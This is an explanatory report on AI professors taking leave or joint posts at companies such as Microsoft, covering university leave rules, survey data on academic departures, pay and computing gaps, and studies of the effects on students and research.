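The table is for a leave that begins in September 2026, taken from a full-time nine-month post by someone who has not used leave before. Hajishirzi and Krishna may have used leave before, and Farhadi does not have a full-time post. The company days include every summer weekday but no consulting on top of the leave.

| Leave | Company days a year | Courses a year | Time on campus | Latest end for associate and full professors | Latest end for assistant professors |
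|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | About 129 | Two | Two-thirds of working time | None fixed | None fixed, but not in the tenure review year |
| 50% | About 163 | One and a half, or one with a buyout | No set share, but includes committees and faculty meetings | June 2032 | June 2028 |
| 80% | About 221 | None specified | No set share, but includes regular meetings with students in person | June 2030 | June 2028 |
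| 100% | 260 | None specified | Same as for 80% | June 2030 | June 2028 |

The school wrote these duties for leaves that run past two years, so a professor could agree to different ones at first. The end dates are the latest possible, because professors must renew each leave every year.

A full-time company job of about 230 days would need a leave of roughly 85%. Someone with a full-time post and no earlier leave would have to choose, no later than 2030, between cutting back at Microsoft and resigning the professorship.

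### Terms that are not public

For each of the three, the following are still unknown:

- whether they are on leave from the university, what share of the job the leave covers and when it started
- how many years of leave the school counts from Apple or Ai2
- whether Microsoft employs them full-time
- how much the university still pays them
- what the university approved on Form 1460, and on what conditions
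- how often they meet their doctoral students, and who else advises them
- whether Microsoft signed an agreement with the university about inventions
- whether they plan to return to the university full-time

Most of the answers would be in the leave forms, Form 1460 and the school's own leave questionnaire. A public records request to the university might produce at least some of these, perhaps with details about students and Microsoft's business removed.

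## Academic AI researchers moving to frontier labs in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no complete public count of professors who work for AI companies. The best recent figures cover new PhDs or professors who leave a university, so they mostly miss people with joint posts. They show few professors leaving computing departments up to 2025. Reports of individual moves suggest that departures sped up in 2026.

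### New PhDs

In 2024, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, down from 77% in 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute argues that this decline challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

But the number of new AI PhDs going into industry rose slightly, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Some of those academic jobs were probably temporary postdoctoral positions, which people often leave for industry.

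The shift may also have been short-lived. The AI Index takes these numbers from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey of university computing departments. The latest edition, *Taulbee Survey 2025*, covers degrees from the 2024–25 academic year. It found that, among 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of new computing PhDs from US universities fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025.

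That survey covers all of computing, so the AI share could have moved differently. Departments also did not know where 578 of the 2,093 people who earned US doctorates in 2025 went. Industry's share was therefore between 45%, if none of them went into industry, and 72%, if all of them did. A rise of under seven points could partly reflect which graduates the departments traced.

In any case, figures on new PhDs cannot show whether professors are leaving.

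### Professors who leave their universities

CRA also asks departments how many faculty they lost and why. In CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 109 departments reported 267 losses for 2025:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Retired | 105 |
| Took an academic job elsewhere | 101 |
| Took a non-academic job | 20 |
| Switched to part-time | 11 |
| Died | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 25 |

Non-academic jobs accounted for 7.5% of the faculty losses, or 20 people, which the Computing Research Association calls modest given companies' demand for computing skills. The surveyed departments had about 3,600 tenured and tenure-track professors. Even if all 20 people came from that group, about 0.6% of it left for non-academic work.

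Departments also hired 55 people from industry in 2025, almost three times as many as they lost to non-academic jobs. However, most took teaching or other jobs off the tenure track, so they would not necessarily replace a professor who ran a research group.

The figure of 20 probably understates how much work professors do for companies. CRA has no category for leave or joint posts. In January 2024 the Allen School had 19 professors with joint posts. Under CRA's categories, it would have reported only those whose university jobs it had permanently reduced, listing them as switches to part-time. Some moves also appear as retirements. Oren Etzioni, for example, retired from the Allen School because of his work at Ai2.

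Universities can also lose people before they arrive. Of the reasons departments gave for failing to fill a job, 46% were that candidates had turned down their offers. CRA does not report where those candidates went, and some surely chose other universities.

Studies of academic careers can also miss professors who take joint posts. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) identifies 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors in all fields. It counts a move only if a professor's employers in one year are all different from those in the next, and it leaves out joint appointments and people who quit academia. Farhadi would not count as having moved even if he spent 90% of his time at Microsoft, because the University of Washington employed him before and after he joined the company.

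Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) had better data for this purpose in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers with US Census records of their employers and earnings over two decades. Such records could in principle show a professor being paid by a university and a company at once. Moves from academia to industry accelerated after 2017, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary from the University of Chicago.

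The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported two more of the study's findings in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and about 70% of those who moved to a company were still in industry five years later. Some of the rest presumably went back to universities.

In a rough count that 爱范儿 cited in July, The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. This is the only count that clearly extends into 2026. It probably includes people with joint posts, but it does not separate them from those who resigned, or recent arrivals from people who moved years ago.

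Computing departments in the United States and Canada had 4,220 tenure-track faculty in 2024–25, according to Stanford HAI. Eighty people would be about 2% of that, and some of the 80 came from other departments. The effect on a single field could still be large if the companies hired several of its leading researchers.

### Seven moves that became public in 2026

Individual cases show how differently professors arrange these moves.

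Details for the first three people in the table come from 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which relays reporting by the technology news site The Information. Details for the others come from *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports; Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026); and The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

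| Professor | University | Company | Date | University status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | On academic leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta | July 2026 | Unclear whether he would teach or be fully on leave |
| Bo Li | Illinois | Meta | July 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Anthropic | On leave there by March 2026 | Leaving the university in autumn 2026 |
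| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI | Announced July 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | Not confirmed | 2026–27 | Away for the year |
| Andrew Hall | Stanford | Not confirmed | 2026–27 | Away for the year |

Levinstein is the only one who clearly left his university. He was a tenured philosopher who went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to stay. A professor on leave can try a company job with little risk and return to the university if it goes badly.

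Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects many more cases like Levinstein's. According to 张, he said departures had risen sharply in 2026 and predicted that most colleagues who had joined AI labs on leave would stay. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

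His prediction is close to the 70% who were still in industry after five years in the study by Akcigit and colleagues. But the comparison is loose, because that figure includes people who had resigned with no university job to return to, and professors on leave should find it easier to go back. It is too early to know what the people in the table will do.

Koyejo's case is the most similar to those of the three Washington professors. He works on AI, he joined a large company's superintelligence group, and it was unclear from the first reports how much work he would still do for his university.

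Minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Tsimerman told reporters that he would soon start in OpenAI's safety division. The remarks Tiku quoted do not mention his professorship.

Jones and Hall are "away" for a year, which suggests they are on leave, though a one-year absence can also become a longer one. The News International named them in an article about Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, and her fear of losing faculty to frontier labs.

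Four of the seven are not computer scientists. Tiku reported that AI companies were also recruiting from philosophy, economics and public policy, partly because of public anxiety about the technology. Between May and July, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs. Jones, an economist, may be the one from Stanford. CRA surveys only computing departments, so it would not count such people even if they resigned.

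Part-time company work is harder to find in news reports, since a professor who still teaches may see no reason to announce it. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), many leading labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group, let established academics keep university posts at least part-time before ChatGPT and continue teaching and training graduate students.

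Another route is to found a company, as Farhadi did earlier with Xnor.ai. A founder usually has less money for computing than a professor who joins Microsoft or Meta, but more control over the research.

### Computing power

The Allen School's point that universities lack computing power holds across the field. In the early 2010s, academic labs working alone developed about 65% of large machine learning models, according to 爱范儿. In the 2020s their share fell below 10%. Stanford HAI puts industry's current share of notable AI models at over 90%.

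Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 36-fold over three years. A university that doubled its own computing power every year would have eight times as much after three years, but its computing power relative to the field would have fallen to less than a quarter of what it was.

Professors who study the theory of learning, or how a finished model behaves, can often work with modest equipment or someone else's open model. But a professor who wants to study how the largest models learn during training has to work somewhere that trains them. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed its data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, 爱范儿 reported.

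Bill Hilf gave much the same reason for Farhadi's departure from Ai2.

### Pay

The pay gap has grown too, at least at the top. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 a year in 2001, about twice the $301,000 earned by the best-paid 1% in academia. By the end of the study, the industry figure was $1.94 million, about five times the academic figure of $392,000. All figures are adjusted for inflation to 2015 dollars.

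These numbers describe a small elite. They are probably relevant to someone as senior as Farhadi, but they show little about what an ordinary professor would gain by moving. Average academic salaries fell in real terms over the same period, which also gives less famous professors a reason to consider leaving.

Pay explains why professors take company jobs better than why they resign from their universities, since a professor on unpaid leave can earn the company salary and keep a tenured post.

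The effects of pay and computing power are hard to separate, because the companies that offer the most of one tend to offer the most of the other. According to the summary, top industry pay jumped after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition. Moves out of academia accelerated only after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers improve predictably with more computing power, so access to it became more valuable. This timing is consistent with pay not being enough by itself, though pay may also take some years to have an effect.

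Universities would find the computing gap much harder to close than the pay gap. Closing a $1.5 million pay gap for each of 15 or 20 top researchers would cost roughly as much per year as OMAI, Ai2's open-model project, and a rich university could afford that. But even OMAI is far too small to compete with the largest company models.

### Federal research funding

Changes in US research funding since 2025 are a plausible third cause, but the evidence that they pushed AI professors into companies is weaker.

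Faculty in many fields seem to be leaving universities. The Hechinger Report's *A great defection threatens to empty universities and colleges* describes an exodus amid political, financial and enrollment problems, and cites a survey in which more than a third of provosts reported higher turnover than usual. But it notes that the trend began before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The acceleration that Akcigit and colleagues found in AI also began years before his return.

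CRA found that the number of professors in computing departments fell at every tenure-track rank from 2024 to 2025, the first time this had happened since at least 2020. It also found that the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% among departments that reported every year. Both declines could reflect worries about grants. Yet the departments expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later. That would be odd if they foresaw a long period of severe cuts, although such plans are often too optimistic.

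Cuts to American grants clearly do not explain some of the moves. Tsimerman worked in Canada, so the cuts would have affected him only indirectly. The Washington professors left Ai2 soon after it won federal money for OMAI, and the reported change in the institute's funding concerned a private foundation.

Federal cuts may affect professors' decisions to return more than their decisions to leave. A professor on leave who expects no grant for students or equipment has less reason to come back, even if the cuts had nothing to do with the decision to go.

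### Hiring between companies

Much of the news about AI recruitment in 2025 covered companies hiring researchers from each other. The best-known example is Meta's recruitment from OpenAI. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), compiled from public reports, lists 27 moves among six frontier labs between January 2025 and late August 2026, 12 of them from OpenAI to Meta in 2025. The list is surely incomplete, since most researchers change jobs without press coverage.

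In a broader analysis of engineers reported by Fortune (2025), those at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Universities do not directly lose anyone when a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta. Stories about these moves are therefore poor evidence of an academic brain drain, even when the researcher used to be a professor. The moves may still affect universities, because competition between companies raises the pay that a university would have to match.

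Joint posts make it harder to distinguish a move out of academia from a move between companies. If GeekWire is right that Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their faculty positions, they changed only their outside employer, from Ai2 to Microsoft. The university could still lose a lot of their time if Microsoft takes more of it than Ai2 did.

### How typical the Washington group is

The three fit the general pattern because they work on large models, which need expensive computing. Their background in open models is also not unusual. One of Koyejo's doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain worked on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for small open models before he went to Google DeepMind, according to 张.

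The uncertainty about their university posts is also typical. Companies announce whom they have hired, and reporters want to know what new hires will build, but few ask how much of their university appointments they will keep.

It is much less common for three professors from one department to join the same company at once. They and the others Microsoft hired from Ai2 already knew how to train models together, an ability a company cannot get by recruiting ten strangers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* similarly argues that teams of dozens to thousands did the work behind scientific successes often credited to famous individuals. Companies have also recruited groups from each other. Three of the researchers on Keenable's list moved together from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta in June 2025.

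The three Washington professors' move is also unusual because they came from a nonprofit. Jain and Levinstein went on leave from universities, whereas the Washington professors had already split their time between a university and Ai2 for years. The Allen School had adapted to this, for example with Farhadi's half-time post, so it probably lost less of their time in March 2026 than if three full-time professors had gone to Microsoft. A count of people leaving universities for companies probably wouldn't show their move, and neither would CRA's survey, which puts nonprofit and company jobs in the same non-academic category.

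Microsoft's headquarters are in Redmond, a suburb of Seattle, so Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna can work there in the morning and meet a student on campus in the afternoon. This makes a real joint post possible, if their jobs at Microsoft leave them enough time. Stanford is also only a few miles from Meta, but a professor in Illinois who joins a company in California cannot easily do both jobs in the same week.

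## What research shows about the effects on universities and students

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022) that when AI professors left a university for industry, its students later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2024.

Their evidence is now fairly old, since it covers departures only up to 2018. More recent studies are mostly about what researchers publish after they move to companies. Few cover professors who keep a university post, as Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna reportedly did.

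### Students' startups after professors leave

Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn and found 211 tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Of the 211, 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept an affiliation. The University of Washington had 12, one of the three highest totals, and they may include Dieter Fox.

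They then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded an AI startup. For each university, they checked whether the number of founders fell after a larger share of its AI professors left. They allowed for lasting differences between universities, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and for trends that affected all universities.

When the yearly departure rate of tenured AI professors was two percentage points higher over the six years before graduation, about 5% fewer graduates became AI founders. The average university in the study had seven AI professors, so the higher rate meant slightly less than one extra departure in six years. That university produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% drop would mean about one fewer founder every 30 years. Stanford produced 125 in nine years, so the same drop would mean one fewer roughly every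 year and a half.

The effect on funding looks much bigger. A rise of 1.2 points in the departure rate four to six years before graduation was associated with 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million per startup. At the average university, that rise amounts to losing a quarter of one professor. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, because it is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much, and the funding data cover only 276 AI startups.

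There is decent evidence that the departures were a cause. They had no measurable effect on graduates who founded other kinds of information technology startups, whereas a general decline at the university probably would have affected them too. The effect was stronger when the departing professors worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and for students with master's degrees or doctorates. Gofman and Jin conclude that students missed out on specialized knowledge.

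They also point out that the effect came mainly from departures four to six years before graduation, when most of the affected students had not yet enrolled. This is true of master's students but less so of doctoral students. Doctorates at the Allen School typically take over six years, so many doctoral students would already have enrolled when the professor left.

Startups are also a narrow measure of how students fare. A graduate who joins a research lab instead of founding a company may have had just as good an education, and the study did not cover advising or time to degree.

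### Full departures and joint posts

Gofman and Jin's main results combine the 70 professors who kept a university affiliation with the 141 who left, so those results cannot show whether joint posts are better or worse for students than resignations.

In *The AI brain drain*, a post on a University of Rochester blog, Gofman (2021) reported on follow-up work that compared professors who left completely with those who kept a university post. To his surprise, students did worse when professors kept a post. He suggested that these professors were distracted from teaching and that their continued presence stopped the university from hiring a full-time replacement.

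This is the most direct evidence against joint posts, but it is limited. Gofman gave no figures, and the main results of the 2022 manuscript do not include the comparison. He also noted that the most prominent professors were the most likely to keep an affiliation. Losing most of a prominent professor's time could hurt students more than losing all of a less accomplished professor's time, even if the joint post itself did some good.

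Gofman also reported that when universities replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, he and Jin found no effect on startups. When the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university, the harm was greater. If this is right, the harm from a joint post depends largely on whether it prevents a good hire. Joint posts probably didn't prevent hires at the Allen School in 2022, when it had more salary money than it could spend. When the school cut Farhadi's post to half-time, it could in principle put the other half toward another professor.

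### What researchers publish after they move

AI researchers publish far fewer papers after they move to companies. In *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved from universities to industry with others who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the other group, and obtaining about six times as many patents. Patents are public too, but they let a company stop others from using an invention.

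These results may include some joint posts, because Akcigit and colleagues classified people by their highest-paying job. A professor on a large leave who earned more from Microsoft than from the university would count as having moved to industry.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on about 150,000 computer scientists to compare those who joined one of six large technology companies, including Microsoft, with those who started tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those who joined the companies were publishing 57% fewer papers relative to the academics. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in the rest of computer science.

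They estimate that the public is missing about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year as a result. They treat these numbers with caution because researchers who want a company job may publish more than usual just before they apply, in which case part of the later drop would have happened anyway.

Within AI, the decline was among the largest in computer vision, where Farhadi and Krishna work, and smallest in natural language processing, Hajishirzi's field.

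Publishing fewer papers does not necessarily reduce a researcher's influence. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big companies became relatively more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth by citations, but less likely to write such papers in other areas of computer science. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move. Both findings could be right if company researchers write a few very widely cited AI papers while their typical paper gets less attention.

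Highly cited papers and original papers also seem to come from different kinds of teams. For *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a student project at the University of Hong Kong, Chow and Poon analyzed 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. They counted each paper's citations over five years and measured how "disruptive" it was. A paper scores high on disruption if later authors cite it without citing the older work it built on. The table gives the chance that a paper reached the top tenth on each measure, adjusted for other differences between papers.

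| Authors work for | Top tenth by citations | Top tenth by disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Universities and companies | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Companies only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

These are correlations, and disruption is only a rough sign of originality. But *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) had already found much the same pattern, in which academic teams produced more novel work and industry teams produced work that was cited more.

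Industry's share of AI research depends on the measure. Akcigit and colleagues found that companies employed 68% of US AI researchers by 2019 and produced 95% of AI patents but only 32% of AI papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that more than 45% of papers at AI conferences had at least one author from industry. Universities therefore remain a major source of published ideas, even though they build few of the leading systems.

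The studies that track people's output cover no moves after 2018, because the researchers needed several years of publications after each move. Companies now keep much of their work on their best models secret, so the drop in papers could well be larger for someone who joined a frontier lab in 2026.

### Papers by people with both affiliations

Daniel Yue, then at Harvard Business School, studied joint posts more directly in *I, Google* (2023). He found 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper. For each researcher, he compared papers written with company colleagues to papers written with university colleagues in the same year.

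At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations and other papers averaged 38, but companies also hire researchers who were already highly cited. This design removes most of that difference by comparing researchers with themselves. Company-backed papers still had a citation advantage of 12% to 44%, depending on the method.

Yue attributes the advantage to company resources such as computing power, data and engineers. The advantage was larger at companies that did more research, which supports this explanation. But his method cannot fully rule out that part of the advantage comes from the ideas themselves, because professors with two jobs might take their most promising ones to the company, which has the means to carry them out.

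The results probably apply only loosely to the three Washington professors. Yue used papers published before 2017, and most of the researchers he studied listed both affiliations in only one year. He also studied only published work, so a professor who wrote one famous paper at a company and kept five other projects secret would look like a success.

### Testing "half a faculty member"

Ed Lazowska's defense of joint posts, that half a professor is better than none, depends on how many professors would otherwise have resigned. If ten professors each ask for 50% leave and the school agrees, it keeps the equivalent of five full-time professors. If it refuses, it keeps three if seven resign, but eight if only two do. Granting leave therefore preserves more faculty time only if more than five of the ten would otherwise have quit.

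Larger leaves are harder to justify this way. Ten professors on 80% leave give the school the equivalent of two full-time professors, so the school gains faculty time only if at least nine of them would otherwise have quit. At 33% leave, four would be enough. Lazowska's argument is therefore strongest for small leaves, which are least useful to a company that wants someone to run a team.

The calculation leaves out hiring. If seven professors resigned and the school replaced four of them with equally good people, it would have seven professors, more than the five it would have kept by granting leave. But unpaid leave also frees salary money, and a star who is around half the time may bring in grants and students that a replacement would not. Some professors may also have joined the school because it allows joint posts.

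Nobody seems to know how many of the Allen School's professors would have quit. General departure rates give a very wide range:

- By 2021, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers were moving to industry each year, according to Akcigit and colleagues. In a school of 75 professors, that would be about 20 people over eight years.
- CRA's 2025 survey suggests that about 0.6% of computing professors left for non-academic jobs in a year. That would be about four people over eight years.

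The school had 19 professors with joint posts after about eight years. Nearly all of them could be people who would otherwise have resigned at the first rate, and about a fifth could be at the second. The first rate is surely too high for professors, because it includes doctoral students and postdocs, who change jobs more readily. The second may be too low for AI, because it covers all of computing and includes departments where people already take leave instead of resigning.

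*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports that, in one model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The Allen School offers its longest large leaves only to associate and full professors, so it may be making its best offer to people who are less likely to quit. However, veterans with average citations are a poor comparison for a leading full professor with an offer from Microsoft.

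UIDP wrote in 2024 that other universities had followed Washington's example. Researchers could settle much of this by comparing resignations at those universities before and after they adopted the policy with resignations at similar universities that did not. If ten more professors went on half-time leave and only two fewer resigned, the policy would mostly be drawing away professors who would otherwise have stayed full-time.

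A second approach would be to compare professors whose leave requests a university narrowly approved with similar professors whose requests it refused. If nearly all those refused leave stayed on full-time, Lazowska's argument would look weak. Miserocchi and colleagues made a similar comparison using papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Authors whose papers were accepted were 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to move to a big technology company within three years than similar authors whose papers were rejected.

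Researchers could use ICLR acceptances to help answer the question, because acceptance seems to bring professors job offers for reasons unrelated to their university's leave rules. Among academics who already had jobs, acceptance raised the chance of moving by about two percentage points. If professors at universities with generous leave responded to such offers by taking leave, while those elsewhere resigned, that would be good evidence for joint posts.

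Payroll records could show whether people eventually return to their universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Payroll records do not show the terms of anyone's leave, and they miss many consulting fees.

A professor's choice when leave runs out is another clue to whether they would otherwise have resigned. Someone who returns full-time was probably never close to quitting for good. At the Allen School, several professors with long-term outside jobs moved to permanent half-time posts. This shows that they did not want to return full-time, but it doesn't show that they would have resigned at the start, before spending years at a company.

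### Computing power, data and teaching

Supporters of joint posts argue that students gain access to computing power and data that a university cannot afford. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) described early joint posts at Facebook, which promoted "dual affiliation" for professors. Berkeley professor Jitendra Malik spent most of his time at Facebook but still advised students at the university. Company researchers also spent less time applying for grants.

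Some evidence suggests that academics get a real share in the resulting work. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in most years after 2012, about 80% of papers written jointly by university and company researchers had a first author from a university. The first author of an AI paper usually does most of the writing and is often a student. However, this does not show how many students get this chance. A company is unlikely to lend thousands of chips to a student whose project has no value to it, and an adviser's job there does not automatically give students access to the company's resources.

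The loss of teaching is easier to see. Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also worked at Facebook, spent half her time on university research but gave up teaching, according to a newspaper profile that Yue quotes. Farhadi and Hajishirzi have no courses scheduled for 2026–27 either.

A department can replace the teacher of an introductory deep learning course more easily than the adviser of a fourth-year doctoral student. Consistent with this, Gofman and Jin found clear effects for graduate students but not for undergraduates. Lost advising time is therefore probably a bigger worry than lost courses, at least at a department that can afford good lecturers.

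A related argument is that professors with company experience teach better. This is plausible in AI, where many problems in training a large model appear only at a scale that universities cannot reach. A professor who has dealt with them can tell students which textbook methods fail, unless the explanation is confidential. UIDP makes the general claim that industry experience carries over to the classroom, but it gives no data, and none of the studies here measured what students learned in class. A professor who teaches no courses can pass the experience on only to a few advisees.

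Gofman and Jin tracked 424 winners of prestigious AI fellowships and found no sign that, when choosing a doctoral program, they avoided universities that had recently lost AI professors. The students may have seen little harm in the departures. Gofman and Jin suggest another explanation, that students may not know about a departure, especially when the professor keeps a university affiliation. An applicant who sees a well-known professor listed on a department's website may assume that the professor works there full time.

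### Research topics and independent criticism

A company can change what its researchers study without giving them orders. Yue found that people with two affiliations were more likely to write about computer science, engineering and natural language processing when they worked with company colleagues, and less likely to apply AI to medicine, biochemistry or physics.

The same comparison is somewhat reassuring, because these people kept doing other kinds of research at their universities. Pineau, for example, worked mainly on health care at McGill. A joint post can therefore protect research that a company would not pay for. It protects less as the company job grows, since someone on 80% leave has only one day a week for everything else.

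Company money may also narrow the range of ideas researchers draw on. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with such funding were more insular and relied more on recent work. *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026), summarizing older research across the sciences, notes that industry partnerships can delay publication and limit data sharing, though other studies found that they made academics more productive.

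More seriously, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns that losing researchers threatens universities' role in providing independent criticism and ethical scrutiny of AI companies. Akcigit and colleagues similarly argue that universities help keep AI accountable by repeating experiments and evaluating systems independently. They add that universities are well placed to do long-term safety research, which companies may neglect.

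Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether Microsoft's AI assistant reveals private data. An adviser who works at Microsoft might give excellent advice on where to look. But finding a leak would embarrass Microsoft and could lower the value of the adviser's shares. Even if the adviser did nothing wrong, the student might switch topics to avoid an awkward conversation, without anyone else knowing.

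Malik told Axios that Facebook's researchers could choose their own topics and publish results that reflected poorly on the company. He had firsthand knowledge, but he was describing his own employer, and Facebook's lab was unusually open in 2018. His account is therefore weak evidence about a team that builds commercial models in 2026.

Not every professor has to be independent of every company, because if Farhadi cannot credibly evaluate Microsoft's models, a colleague without ties to the company can. Finding such a colleague is harder when most of the experts in a small field have similar ties. In a neighboring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that long-running industry funding and collaboration went mostly to a small number of academics. A similar pattern in AI would leave many independent critics, but perhaps few with recent experience of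 training the largest models.

One advantage of joint posts over less formal ties is that readers can see them, as long as authors list both employers. Yue found that some researchers with two affiliations listed only the university on some of their papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) identified industry ties in natural language processing from the affiliations printed on papers, a method that would miss a Microsoft employee who listed only the University of Washington.
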